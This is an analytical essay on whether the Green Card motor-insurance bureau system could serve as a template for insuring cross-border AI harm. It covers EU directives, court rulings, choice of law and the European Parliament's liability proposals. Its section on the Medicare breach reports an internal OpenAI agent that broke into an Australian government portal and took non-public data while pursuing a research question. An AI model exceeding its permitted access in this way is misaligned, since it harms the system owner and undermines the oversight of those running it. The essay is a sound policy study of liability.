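# Cross-border compulsory motor insurance as a model for AI deployment liability

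## How victims of foreign drivers are paid, and why AI harm raises the same problem

The Green Card System is an arrangement among motor insurers in about fifty countries, most of them European, that gets people paid when a foreign vehicle injures them or damages their property. It is named after the international certificate proving that a vehicle has the liability insurance required by the country it visits. The motor insurers of each member country form an association, the bureau, which handles claims against visiting vehicles and guarantees claims against its own country's vehicles abroad. The members never agreed on a shared accident law, so fault and the amount of compensation still depend on where the accident happens. AI systems now cause harm across borders too, and the people they harm have no such bureau, which raises the question of how much of the motor arrangement would carry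 over.

Suppose a car with Polish plates knocks down a cyclist in Berlin. The driver stops, but is back in Poznań by evening. The cyclist has a broken wrist, a ruined bicycle and a photograph of the number plate. She doesn't know who insures the car, and the insurer works in another country and another language. Accidents like this are routine. *Statistics 2012* (2013), from the Council of Bureaux, the bureaux' umbrella organisation, lists 12,420 accidents in Germany involving vehicles registered in Poland, more than for any other pair of countries that year.

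Without the bureau system, the cyclist would have to trace the driver, find out who insures him and press a claim in Poland. Instead she can write to the German bureau, DBGK. DBGK's *Claim Settlement* explains that the bureau assumes the obligations of a third-party liability insurer for the foreign car. (Third-party liability insurance pays people whom the insured person or firm has harmed, up to a stated sum.) She can claim against DBGK just as she would against a German driver's insurer, and the Polish plate is enough to show that the car falls under the system. DBGK normally passes the file to a member insurer or a claims firm, which settles it under German law. The bill is then sent to Poland.

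### Liability, insurance and guarantee

Ordinary speech runs together three questions that this accident raises, and the system works by keeping them apart.

The applicable law is the national law that decides whether someone is liable and how much the victim gets. Blees notes in *Cross-border traffic accidents and claims handling in Europe* that this is usually the law of the place where the accident happened. If the cyclist rode through a red light, German law may give her less, or nothing, and no insurer or bureau will make up the difference.

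The driver's insurer in Poland normally pays the victim. Its policy has to meet the requirements of the country the car is visiting, so the German minimum applies in Berlin even if the driver doesn't know about it.

Two bureaux guarantee payment. The German bureau settles the cyclist's claim as the handling bureau, the one in the country where the accident happened. The Polish bureau is the guaranteeing bureau, the one in the vehicle's home country, and it repays the German bureau if the insurer does not. The cyclist never has to deal with the Polish bureau.

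The difference between paying claims and guaranteeing them is hard to see while insurers meet their obligations, but it becomes clear when there is no insurer. According to Blees, the guarantee holds even when the visiting driver's Green Card is forged and, between countries that accept a licence plate as proof of insurance, even when the car is uninsured, so the victim is still paid when someone is liable but nobody is insured.

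This system relies on two promises from each bureau, set out in the preamble to the Council of Bureaux's *Internal Regulations* (2025). Each bureau assures its own government that foreign insurers will follow local law and compensate the people their customers injure in that country, and it assures the bureaux of other countries that its own member insurers will meet their commitments. Private money backs both promises, as each bureau must have an independent financial structure based on the joint commitment of all insurers licensed to sell compulsory motor cover in its market.

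### From border policies to number plates

Until the 1950s, a motorist crossing a European border had to buy "border insurance", which was valid only in the country that sold it. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden were the exception, having set up a cross-border scheme before the Second World War, according to *75 years of the "Green Insurance Card"*, an article by the German Insurance Association (GDV). In 1948, at Switzerland's suggestion, the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe set up a sub-committee to deal with the problem for the rest of the continent. DBGK's *Foundations of the Green Card System* describes how the sub-committee modelled its work on the Scandinavian scheme and drew up a single certificate for every country to accept.

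Recommendation No 5 of 25 January 1949, which was not a treaty, invited governments to ask their motor insurers to make agreements with one another. The insurers' representatives adopted the text of the Inter-Bureaux Agreement in November 1951. The card came into use on 1 January 1953, according to the history of the system by NBI and NGF, the Swiss bureau and guarantee fund. Nineteen countries took part at the launch.

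The governments left their liability laws alone and let the insurers bind each other by contract, which is much easier to arrange than a convention on damages. But for anyone thinking of copying this, it matters that the recommendation was about visits to countries where motor insurance was already compulsory, so the card extended an existing duty to insure across the border rather than creating one.

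The next change ended border checks. A European Community directive of 24 April 1972 proposed that the member states' bureaux guarantee each other's vehicles based on registration alone, and the bureaux signed an agreement to do so on 16 October. From then on, each vehicle was "normally based" in one country, usually determined by its registration plate, and that country's bureau guaranteed it whether or not the driver had a card. In 1991 the bureaux combined this and later agreements into one document, which by GDV's count now covers 39 countries. Drivers from those countries no longer need a card to drive in the others.

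The European Union's rules developed alongside the insurers' agreements. Directive 2009/103/EC combined the earlier motor insurance directives, and Directive 2021/2118 amended it, chiefly to protect victims when an insurer goes bankrupt. Neither directive addresses the first of the cyclist's questions. EUR-Lex's *Civil liability insurance for motor vehicles*, the EU's official summary, states that civil liability and the award of compensation "remain a matter for Member States". DBGK says that harmonisation "is hardly to be expected", and the laws do still differ after seventy years, although victims get paid.

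### Who pays in four cases

European law has separate compensation procedures for people hit at home by a visiting car, people hit while travelling abroad, and cases where no insurer can pay. Unlike the Green Card system, the procedures for travelling victims and insolvent insurers apply only within the EU or the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway).

| Case | Where the victim claims | Who bears the cost |
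|---|---|---|
| A visiting vehicle is at fault and the victim lives in the country of the accident | The handling bureau, or the foreign insurer's approved representative in that country | The foreign insurer; if it does not pay, the guaranteeing bureau |
| A local vehicle injures someone visiting from another country | The insurer's claims representative in the victim's home country; if none exists or none replies, the compensation body there | The insurer; if the victim's compensation body had to step in, its counterpart in the insurer's country repays it |
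| The vehicle is uninsured or nobody can identify it | The guarantee fund of the country of the accident; a visiting victim can go to the compensation body at home | For an uninsured vehicle, the fund of the country where it is normally based; for an unidentified one, the fund of the country of the accident |
| The insurer is insolvent | A designated body in the victim's country of residence | The equivalent body in the insurer's home country |

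A guarantee fund compensates victims of uninsured or unidentified vehicles and is usually financed by a levy on insured motorists or insurers. However, if a visiting car has a valid plate but no policy, and the victim is a local, the handling bureau pays instead and bills the guaranteeing bureau directly.

In all four cases the victim can claim from somebody in the country where the victim lives or where the accident happened. Collecting money across borders falls to institutions that do it routinely.

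Blees thinks highly of the Green Card route, reporting "very few complaints" from victims and very few disputes between bureaux over repayment, but finds the route for visiting victims more complicated. Insurers are in a stronger position there and no central body steers the process, so less is known about how well it treats people. Blees gives no complaint figures for either route, so the comparison rests on expert judgement. It still seems sound, because someone hit by a visiting car has a bureau that is answerable for the claim from the first day, while a visiting victim normally has to wait for an insurer to fail before a public body takes over.

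### How large the system is

GDV reports around 375,000 cross-border accidents a year among up to 500 million vehicles and about 1,500 insurers. Its article is undated but marks the 75th anniversary of a body founded in 1949, so the figure dates from about 2024. *71% of British public don't know about essential system for driving abroad*, a release by MIB, the British bureau, reports that 7.5 million victims received compensation over twenty years. That is exactly 375,000 a year, which suggests that the annual figure is a rounded average rather than a new count.

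In the last detailed table, for 2012, the bureaux reported 355,759 accidents, with data missing for Albania, Iceland and Israel. Germany, France and Italy accounted for about 42 percent of them. Total volume has therefore not changed much in a decade, but its make-up has. Ukrainian vehicles had nearly 15,000 accidents abroad in 2025, according to a board member of the Ukrainian bureau interviewed in *Oleksandr Salaychuk Board Member of the Motor (Transport) Insurance Bureau of Ukraine* (Ghetu, 2026). The 2012 table shows, for example, 290 accidents involving Ukrainian vehicles in Germany and 898 in Poland.

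Counts of member countries range from 47 to 50, partly because membership has changed. Israel has left, and the other bureaux have suspended Russia, Belarus and Iran.

The 375,000 accidents a year amount to roughly one for every 1,300 of the 500 million vehicles. Each is a separate event with its own driver and victim. The system has handled a great many small claims, and a new scheme for AI would start without comparable experience.

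### When an AI system does the harm

The cyclist's case involved two countries, but an AI case can easily involve four. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical advice chatbot on an openly released American model. The American company is the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the Southeast Asian firm is the deployer, which uses the system in its own activity. To extend the example, a carer in a third country might ask the chatbot about a dose for a relative in a fourth and get a wrong answer. In Tran's view, the deployer's liability may be fairly clear within its own country, but the foreign provider's responsibility remains legally unsettled.

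The cyclist's questions are all harder to answer in this case. The place of the accident, which in Berlin settled the applicable law without much argument, could be where the relative took the dose, where the carer typed the question or where the deployer has its office. The deployer may have no insurance that covers bad advice from a chatbot, and the chatbot has no plate to identify any insurer. If there is an insurer, no other body guarantees that the victim will be paid. Non-medical harm raises the same problems. Tran also recalls the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, an American company, after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would have had to begin with an argument about which court should hear it and which country's law applied.

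Most people harmed by a foreign AI system are in their own country when it reaches them, as the Polish car reached Berlin. Their situation therefore matches the Green Card route, in which victims claim through a bureau in their own country, rather than the more awkward route for people injured while visiting another country.

### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a real case, drawing on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, was working on a question about medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented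 the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent activity. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody read the message for about a day and a half.

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials, or of deleted data. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the incident "relatively minor" but also serious. The visible effect was extra work for Services Australia's security staff, who spent days confirming and repairing the weakness, some of them overnight.

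No compensation claim or payment has been publicly reported. OpenAI apologised and promised an Australian task force, as reported in The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). The government's plans, set out in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), include a safety regulator with power to enforce "significant penalties". The government has also accepted a recommendation to consider a new offence of failing to prevent harm by one's own AI model. These measures may well make another breach less likely, but they do not give future victims anyone to claim compensation from.

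Liability is unsettled too. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer interviewed for Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), thinks existing computer offences fit AI agents poorly. In law, an agent cannot intend or know anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove that whoever deployed it had the intention or knowledge, which is very difficult when the operator neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did. Hattie was discussing criminal law. Civil claims for damages have different tests, but any claim that depends on proving fault would face a similar problem.

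This was an easy case. OpenAI had both developed and deployed the agent, so there could be no dispute between a provider in one country and a deployer in another. It had the means to pay and it owned up, and the victim was a national government. Suppose instead that a ten-person company in a third country had been running someone else's model, and that the data had belonged to the patients of a small clinic. The company might then be judgment-proof, with too few assets to pay the damages it owes, and a patient who won in court would collect little or nothing. Motor insurance became compulsory largely because of drivers who couldn't pay the damages they owed.

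The breach also shows that a victim of AI harm may not know about it for weeks, which rarely happens in motor accidents. The cyclist knew at once that a car had hit her, whereas Services Australia learned of the breach twelve weeks later, from the party that had caused it. Under the Internal Regulations, a bureau must start investigating as soon as it hears of an accident, without waiting for a formal claim, but an Australian AI bureau with the same rule would have had nothing to investigate until September.

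### Whether anyone has proposed a bureau for AI

No one seems to have worked out a proposal for applying the bureau model to AI yet. Tran's study of compensation for cross-border AI harm is the closest in subject, but it draws on other precedents, namely vaccine injury schemes, financial rescues, nuclear liability and environmental regimes. Tran also describes the paper as diagnostic and does not propose a specific institutional design.

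The choice of precedents leaves a gap that the motor system would fill. Tran sorts risks by their complexity and how quickly they need a response. The simplest group has identifiable victims, measurable losses and a short time to put things right, and Tran thinks private insurance can handle much of it. Even these cases are difficult across borders, because jurisdiction is uncertain, compensation standards differ and some countries have weak courts or hardly any insurance market. Traffic accidents belong in this group, and the bureaux were set up to get around the first two problems. Nuclear liability, which deals with reactor accidents, is a less useful precedent for cases like that of the patient who took the wrong dose.

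The bureau model also addresses one of Tran's main worries, that a publicly backed compensation scheme would leave AI companies with the profits and taxpayers with the losses. Insurers fund the motor guarantee and pass the cost on, through premiums, to the motorists who create the risk. But each bureau gets its money from the insurers in its own market, so a guarantee would have little money behind it in a country where that market barely exists. Tran warns that this is true of some of the countries that will use AI systems built elsewhere.

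## Deciding who must insure and against which harm

A bureau can afford to guarantee foreign vehicles because it expects an insurer to pay for most of the harm they cause. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/103/EC* (2009) states that an agreement between bureaux presupposes that every vehicle travelling in the Community is insured. An AI bureau would also need the deployments it guarantees to be insured, so the law would have to specify who must buy insurance and what harm it must cover.

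### One vehicle, one policy, one holder

Article 3 of the directive requires each member state to ensure that insurance covers civil liability for the use of vehicles normally based in its territory, which usually means vehicles with its plates. The article leaves it to national law to specify who must buy the policy. In Slovenia, for example, the vehicle's owner must buy it. Many countries tie the duty to registration, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2021/2118* (2021). In those countries, people may use a vehicle only while it is registered, and it must be insured for as long as it is registered and in use.

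A register of vehicles is then also a list of everyone who should have a policy. Because the policy belongs to the vehicle, it makes little difference to the cyclist in Berlin whether the owner, a relative or an employee was driving. She also has a direct claim, which means she can claim from the wrongdoer's insurer without first suing the wrongdoer. If the insurer thinks somebody else contributed to the accident, it pays her first and argues with that party afterwards. Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and (compulsory) insurance*, call motor cover the perfect example of placing the duty to insure on the one party that controls an activity.

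A government may exempt some vehicles from the duty to insure, such as its army's lorries or a type of vehicle with a special plate, but it must then make sure that another body pays the victims. For exempt types of vehicle, that body is the guarantee fund, which treats them as uninsured. A country can therefore keep the duty to insure fairly narrow and still compensate victims, provided that the fund has enough money.

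### Farm tractors and the meaning of "use"

In August 2007, Damijan Vnuk was on a ladder at a Slovenian barn where people were storing hay. A tractor reversing a trailer towards the barn hit the ladder, and he fell. He claimed €15,944.10 from the tractor's insurer and lost, on the ground that compulsory insurance covered a tractor used as a means of transport but not one used as a machine.

The Slovenian Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what "use of vehicles" meant in EU motor insurance law. The Court ruled that countries could not each define the term for themselves, as it summarised in *The Court clarifies the scope of the protection of victims of accidents* (2014). The term covers any use consistent with the vehicle's normal function. Reversing a trailer into a barn seemed to qualify, though the Court left that finding to the Slovenian judges. In interpreting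 the term, the Court relied largely on the purpose of the legislation, which lawmakers had repeatedly strengthened to protect victims.

The Vnuk ruling had consequences well beyond farms. A specialist cited in New Law Journal's *Motor insurance impact of Vnuk* (2014) thought that even cars driven only on private property might now need insurance. In 2017 the Court of Justice limited the ruling by holding that "use" does not cover an accident that happens while a tractor's principal function is to generate power for other work.

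The 2021 directive wrote these rulings into law. A vehicle is in use whenever it is serving as a means of transport at the time of the accident, whatever the terrain and whether or not it is moving. The directive also narrowed its scope to exclude vehicles that go no faster than 14 km/h, vehicles of up to 25 kg that go no faster than 25 km/h, and electric bicycles that still need pedalling. Lawmakers saw too little evidence that these vehicles injure people on the scale that cars do, and feared that compulsory insurance would discourage people from adopting them.

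The Medicare breach shows why an AI law would face the same problem. OpenAI was using its agent internally, on a research question, and had not sold it or offered it to the public. A duty to insure AI products on the market would not have covered it, just as a duty limited to public roads would not have covered the tractor. But the Court's solution would be hard to apply to AI, because a tractor has only a couple of normal functions, whereas a general-purpose model may draft a letter, write software and suggest a dose of medicine. An AI law would have to define the insured activity by declared use, by the kind of harm, or by both.

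### Exclusions and the victim

Compulsory insurance does little for victims if the insurer can refuse to pay whenever the insured person behaves badly. In *Criminal proceedings against Rafael Ruiz Bernáldez* (1996), a Spanish court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether a motor policy could exclude damage caused by a drunk driver. The Court ruled that it could not. The insurer must pay the people the driver hurt, though it may then recover the money from the insured.

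Article 13 of the 2009 directive applies the same principle to drivers who lack the owner's permission, have no licence or break technical rules on the vehicle's condition and safety. Insurers can exclude these drivers in their policies but can't use the exclusions against victims. One exception is that an insurer may refuse to pay a passenger who got into a car knowing that it was stolen. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union rules that insurance company cannot refuse* reports a 2024 judgment that an insurer could not reject an accident victim's claim because of a false declaration to the insurer, even one the victim had made, unless the claim was an abuse of rights.

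AI policies would need a similar rule. A deployer might switch off a safety filter, skip an update or tell the insurer that a medical chatbot only books appointments. Insurers would naturally exclude each of these, and each makes an accident more likely. If the exclusions applied to victims' claims, victims would lose cover in many of the cases where they needed it. Otherwise, insurers would have to try to recover payouts from deployers who may have no money, and raise premiums to allow for that.

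Deliberate harm is harder to insure. The 2021 directive allows some countries to exclude the worst deliberate acts from motor cover, but only if victims get nearly the same compensation from another source. Drivers rarely use their cars as weapons, whereas fraudsters and hackers use AI to cause harm, so an AI scheme that copied this rule could pay much more for intentional harm than motor schemes do.

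### What the European Parliament proposed

European lawmakers have twice considered requiring insurance for intelligent machines, as they do for motor vehicles. In a resolution on robotics, the European Parliament (2017) suggested compulsory insurance similar to that for cars, with a fund for damage that no policy covered. It noted that, unlike motor insurance, which covers human acts and failures, robot insurance would have to take account of everyone in the chain who might be responsible.

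The resolution named no sums but asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to examine several options. Producers or owners might have to insure particular categories of robot. Those who paid into the fund might get limited liability in return, and they might pay once, when the robot went on sale, or throughout its life. Each robot might have a number in a Union register, where anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund. The most sophisticated robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

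The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) dropped the idea of electronic persons, declaring it unnecessary to give AI systems legal personality. It also set out a complete draft regulation that covered software as well as robots. Parliament adopted the resolution by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions.

The draft focused on operators and compared their control over the risk to a car owner's. A frontend operator, roughly a deployer, benefits from running the system and has some control over its risk. A backend operator, such as the provider of an online model, continuously defines the technology's features and supplies data and essential support. Both kinds of operator would be strictly liable for high-risk systems, meaning liable even without fault, and would have to carry insurance. The Commission would keep an exhaustive list of high-risk systems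 and review it at least every six months. Operators of other systems would be liable only for fault, but would have to prove that they had taken proper care.

For high-risk systems, Parliament's draft capped what an operator owed at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for "significant immaterial harm" that led to a verifiable economic loss. All the victims of a single operation of the system shared the cap, so if one error injured ten people who had each lost €500,000, each would receive €200,000. In motor law, by contrast, the €6.45 million per accident for injuries is the minimum an insurer must cover. Under the draft, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT falsely linked to a bribery scandal would have had to prove such an economic loss. Even then, if the system was not on the high-risk list, its operator could have avoided paying by proving that it had taken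 proper care.

Neither resolution became law. The Commission's AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, left compulsory insurance to a later review.

### Provider, deployer or system

Faure and Li give the example of a robot waiter that collapses and drops its plates on a guest, burning her. If the software was badly designed, the developer is probably liable. If the restaurant ignored the instructions, the restaurant probably is. The guest can't easily tell which, and if the two firms have separate policies, each insurer has a reason to wait for the other to pay. Parliament's draft would have let her claim the full amount from either operator, but it would have required both to insure. Faure and Li think that requiring everyone who might be liable to insure makes no sense, because the costs add up. The duty should fall on one party that people can find, that controls the risk and that can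 pay.

A provider that runs its own model online does well on all three counts. Such companies are few and well known, they can change or withdraw the model, and the largest can pay substantial damages. They may be based abroad, but Parliament's draft dealt with that by requiring foreign producers to appoint a liability representative within the Union. The main weakness is that providers have little control over how others use their models. The American company in Tran's example did not decide to turn its model into a medical adviser, and does not know whether anyone checks the answers. If providers had to insure every use of their models, cautious deployers would pay for careless ones, unless providers monitored each customer and set prices according to risk.

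The deployer picks the task, chooses the model and decides whether a person reviews the results. Parliament expected that the operator would often be the first party visible to the victim, although it also recognised that people often do not know an AI system is operating. Many deployers could not pay a large award, which is a reason to make them insure. Few drivers could fund a stranger's lifelong care either, but most can afford a premium.

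Attaching the policy to each deployed system would come closest to the motor rule. The preamble to Parliament's draft proposed looking into linking insurance to the product instead of the responsible person, although the articles put the duty on operators. But it is hard to decide what counts as one system. A car is a single object with a chassis number, whereas a company can run a thousand copies of a model in the morning and ten in the afternoon, replace the model overnight, or let it hand part of a task to another company's model. A more workable unit would be a declared deployment, meaning a named firm using a named model for a stated purpose. Since the system has no money, the firm would pay the premium, much as a car's owner does.

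The deployer would therefore hold the policy, which would cover a declared use, and the insurer would pay victims before seeking any contribution from the provider. A company that runs an agent it built, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case, would be the deployer and have the same duty to insure as any other.

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this arrangement. Their developers publish the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, alter and run it. The developer can't recall the copies or see what people do with them. Under Parliament's definition, a developer that published a model and then stopped supporting it would not be a backend operator, because it would no longer provide anything on a continuous basis. Only the firm running the model would have to insure.

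A car's owner has to insure it even if the carmaker closed decades ago. A duty to insure that falls on deployers works the same way for open-weight models, whereas a duty on providers would leave those models without cover. The Southeast Asian firm in Tran's example would have to buy a policy, and its insurer would have to assess the model without much help from the company that made it.

The motor rule can't solve the problem of anonymity. Someone running a downloaded model on a rented server needs no equivalent of a number plate, and a victim may never find out who ran it. Such victims resemble people hit by a driver who fled, and only a fund could pay them. The European Parliament's 2017 option of a single payment when a robot goes on the market suggests one way to finance such a fund, because open-weight developers lose control of a model once they publish it. But many of these models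 bring in no money directly, and a flat charge would burden a university laboratory much more than a large company.

### When compulsion is justified

Faure and Li would make financial cover compulsory only where an activity may cause serious damage and the liable party may be unable to pay for it. They argue that when the liable party can pay, it has every reason to be careful and victims are already protected.

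Suppose a company with assets of €200,000 runs a system that has a 1% chance each year of causing €2 million of harm. The expected harm is €20,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is only €2,000, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on precautions or insurance. If the law requires the company to insure for the full €2 million and the insurer prices the risk accurately, the company pays for all the harm it can be expected to cause, and it can lower the premium by becoming safer.

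Faure and Li think Parliament's list of high-risk systems does not match this problem well. Their example is software that screens job applicants, which the Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act classed as high-risk. Such software can treat people unfairly, but it won't necessarily bankrupt the company that uses it. Driving meets both parts of their test because drivers can cause enormous harm and often own little.

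Faure and Li also warn that if the law accepts only insurance, insurers become "de facto licensors" of AI, because no firm could use a system that they declined to cover. They would also accept bank guarantees, a company's own reserves and pools in which firms share losses. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid from its own resources. Shipowners have long covered one another through mutual associations. Many hospitals do the same for malpractice, and this arrangement could suit hospitals that use AI in diagnosis.

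The test is convincing in principle but hard to apply to a technology, because firms using the same technology differ in their ability to pay. A hospital chain and a ten-person company may run the same chatbot with the same risk to patients, but only the small company is likely to be judgment-proof. The law could list uses that can cause serious harm, require insurance for them, and exempt any firm that proves it has enough assets, as OpenAI probably could.

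Faure and Li also want evidence of serious potential losses and of insolvency risk before any duty to insure begins, but this part of their argument is weaker. In 2022, they complained that hardly any information existed about the losses AI might cause. Some of that information will come only from claims, and a person harmed by a firm without money has little reason to bring one. Waiting for a record of unpaid victims could take a long time, while victims bear their own losses.

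### The insurers' objections

The insurance industry has opposed a general duty to insure from the start. On the day of the 2017 vote, Insurance Europe criticised the idea of a "blanket" compulsory scheme in a statement carried in EUbusiness' *Concerns raised over European Parliament robotics report* (2017), although the resolution had referred to specific categories of robot. Insurance Europe is a federation of 39 national associations whose members collect about 95 percent of European premium income.

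Insurance Europe's *Liability issues* sets out the federation's general position that compulsory insurance works only with enough data, sufficiently similar risks, adequate competition and enough capacity among both insurers and reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers. In January 2025, Insurance Europe argued that AI meets none of these conditions because the term covers such a wide range of uses. It predicted that premiums would rise, cover would have gaps and insured firms would take less care. It also asked how anyone would find the operators who had to insure, since AI has no obvious equivalent of a vehicle register.

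The federation has a commercial interest here. Compulsory insurance would bring its members customers, but it could also take away their freedom to choose risks, prices and terms, a freedom the 2025 paper repeatedly defends. The paper may still be right, because insurers are best placed to judge whether they can price a risk, and some have been trying to avoid AI risks. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked American regulators for permission to explore excluding liabilities tied to businesses' use of AI.

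The lack of a register is the easiest objection to answer, because states can create one, as they did for vehicles. The European Parliament proposed a Union register for robots in 2017, eight years before the federation's paper. If the duty to insure covered only certain uses, the register could be much smaller than if it covered every firm with a chatbot, and in fields such as medicine the authorities already know who provides care. Operators who hide would still be hard to find, as uninsured drivers are.

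The objection that AI systems vary too much is stronger. Mopeds and lorries differ, but both mostly cause collisions, and insurers have decades of claims data for each. A diagnostic tool and a trading agent pose almost entirely different risks. This is an argument against one policy for all AI, and Faure and Li also reject a single solution, preferring to treat each application separately. It is a much weaker argument against requiring insurance for a single kind of system, such as those that advise on medication.

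Even without insurance, a company with €200,000 in assets ignores most of the harm it might do. An insurer that inspects the company and sets conditions could make it more careful, but one that charges every company the same premium would not.

A duty on deployers to buy insurance conflicts with insurers' freedom of contract. The duty does not by itself oblige anyone to sell cover, and a refusal would shut the deployer down. In motor insurance, Italy required insurers to accept every applicant on terms the insurers had fixed in advance. According to Lloyd's Law Reporter's *Commission of the European Communities v Italy*, the European Court of Justice found in 2009 that this rule restricted foreign insurers' entry to the market. Few companies want to sell AI cover, so deterring some of them could do serious damage. Faure and Li's wider choice of financial guarantees seems the better answer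 for AI, at least until more insurers enter the market.

### A narrow duty or a broad one

A narrow duty to insure would apply to listed uses that can seriously injure people or ruin them financially. A broad duty would apply to every deployer, which could mean almost every business if AI were defined as Parliament defined it, to include "simple statistics". Under a broad duty, a shop that used a model to write product descriptions would need a policy against harm it is very unlikely to cause.

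The broad duty has advantages. Nobody would have to argue about whether a use was on the list, whereas courts spent years deciding when motor insurance had to cover tractors. Far more firms would pay premiums. New uses would also have cover from the first day. Under Parliament's draft, a change to the list took effect six months after its adoption, so a new kind of system that appeared just after a review could remain outside the duty to insure for a year. Parliament tried to close this gap by making some additions retroactive to the first serious incident. That would make the operator strictly liable for the incident, but the operator could not buy insurance for it after it had happened.

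A narrow duty to insure is the better place to start. It meets most of Insurance Europe's practical objections, and it fits Faure and Li's test if wealthy firms can prove their assets instead of buying insurance. It would also let insurers learn from one kind of claim at a time. European lawmakers made a similar choice in 2021, when they left electric bicycles out of compulsory motor insurance.

But the narrow duty would not have covered the Medicare breach, because few people would have thought to list an agent researching health spending. If a ten-person company had been running that agent, the clinic's patients would have needed a guarantee fund to compensate them. Motor guarantee funds can pay for harm done by exempt and uninsured vehicles because most motorists are insured and share the cost. If only a short list of AI uses required insurance, most deployers would be uninsured, and a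 levy on the insured few would make them pay for harm done by everyone else. The levy would therefore also have to apply to AI companies that had no duty to insure.

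## Fixing the cover when liability laws differ

An insurer in Poznań that sells a motor policy doesn't know whether the car will cause an accident in Germany, France or Ireland, which have different tests for liability and award different sums for the same injury. The motor system leaves those differences in place and standardises what the policy must cover. The insurer must pay whatever the driver owes under the law that applies to the accident, at least up to a minimum sum. An AI policy could contain the same promise, but it would be of little use if courts couldn't agree on which law applied, or if that law made nobody liable.

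### Finding the applicable law

Courts in every EU country except Denmark use the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007* (2007), usually called Rome II, to choose the law for accidents and other wrongs. Article 4 applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if the cause or indirect consequences are elsewhere. If the victim and the person claimed to be liable both live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from both rules when the case is "manifestly more closely connected" with another country.

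The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the rule on indirect consequences in *Lazar* (2015). A man living in Romania sought compensation after his daughter died in a road accident in Italy. He suffered his own loss in Romania, but the Court treated it as an indirect consequence of her death, so Italian law governed his claim.

About half of the EU's members apply the *Convention on the law applicable to traffic accidents* (1971), a Hague treaty that takes precedence over Rome II. The Hague Conference on Private International Law's status table, *Convention of 4 May 1971 on the Law Applicable to Traffic Accidents*, lists 21 parties. Thirteen are EU members, including France, Poland and Spain but not Germany or Italy.

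The convention also applies the law of the place of the accident by default, but its exceptions depend on where the vehicle is registered. NBI-NGF's *Hague Convention*, a guide from the Swiss bureau and guarantee fund, gives the example of a German car that crashes in Switzerland without involving another vehicle. German law governs the claims of passengers who live outside Switzerland. If the car also damages a garden wall, Swiss law governs the wall owner's claim.

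Rome II and the convention can lead to different results. Suppose two friends who live in Germany hire a car with French plates and hit a tree near Lyon, and the passenger is hurt. A German court would apply German law, because both friends live in Germany. A French court would apply French law, because the car was registered in the country where it crashed. The passenger can sue the insurer in either country and may well pick the one where the law applied is better for them. Each court can still identify a single law for the claim without much trouble.

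That law governs nearly everything: whether the driver is liable, whether the victim's own carelessness counts, which losses qualify, how much they are worth and how long the victim has to claim. Courts still take account of local traffic rules, so a Polish driver in Dublin can't justify driving on the right. Under the preamble to Rome II, courts should also consider the actual circumstances of someone injured abroad, including the cost of aftercare, which may be much higher at home than where the accident happened.

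### One premium, the higher cover

Under Articles 3 and 14 of the EU's 2009 motor insurance directive, a compulsory policy must cover injury and damage in other member states according to the law in force there. A single premium must cover the whole EU for the full term of the contract. In each country, the policy must provide the cover required there or in the vehicle's home country, whichever is higher.

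France, for example, requires unlimited cover for injuries. A car from a country that requires only the EU minimum therefore has unlimited cover while it is in France. A French car in that country keeps its French cover, because the French cover is higher. Some insurers used to cancel policies when a car stayed abroad for too long. The European Parliament and Council ruled out that practice, noting that it conflicted with the single premium.

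Article 9, which the 2021 amendments rewrote, sets the minimum sums. For injuries, a country must require cover of at least €6.45 million per accident, however many people are hurt, or €1.3 million per victim. For property, the minimum is €1.3 million per accident. Countries may require more.

The choice between the two minimums for injuries matters in serious accidents. If one person needs €3 million of lifelong care, the minimum per accident covers all of it, while the minimum per victim leaves the driver personally owing €1.7 million. If a car hits six people who each lose €1.3 million, the minimum per victim covers the full €7.8 million, while the minimum per accident falls €1.35 million short.

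These sums will soon change. The European Commission must review them against consumer prices every five years. The first period ends on 22 December 2026, and the Commission then has six months to adjust them.

The European Parliament and Council also took into account that few accidents seriously injure several people, though they wanted the minimums to fully compensate very serious injuries. A limit per accident would be harder to set for AI, since one faulty update to a medical chatbot could produce wrong doses for hundreds of patients. Lawmakers would have to decide whether that was one accident or hundreds. A minimum per victim would avoid this question, but would put no limit on the insurer's total loss.

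### What national law may still limit

National law still governs liability, so the Court of Justice has had to distinguish rules on liability from rules on insurance cover. A national rule that reduces a payment can be either.

*Drozdovs* (2013) concerned a Latvian child who lost both parents in a road accident. Latvian rules capped the motor insurer's payment for the child's grief at 100 lats (about €142) for each parent. The Court held that if the driver was liable for this kind of loss, a country could not cap the insurance payment below the directive's minimum sums.

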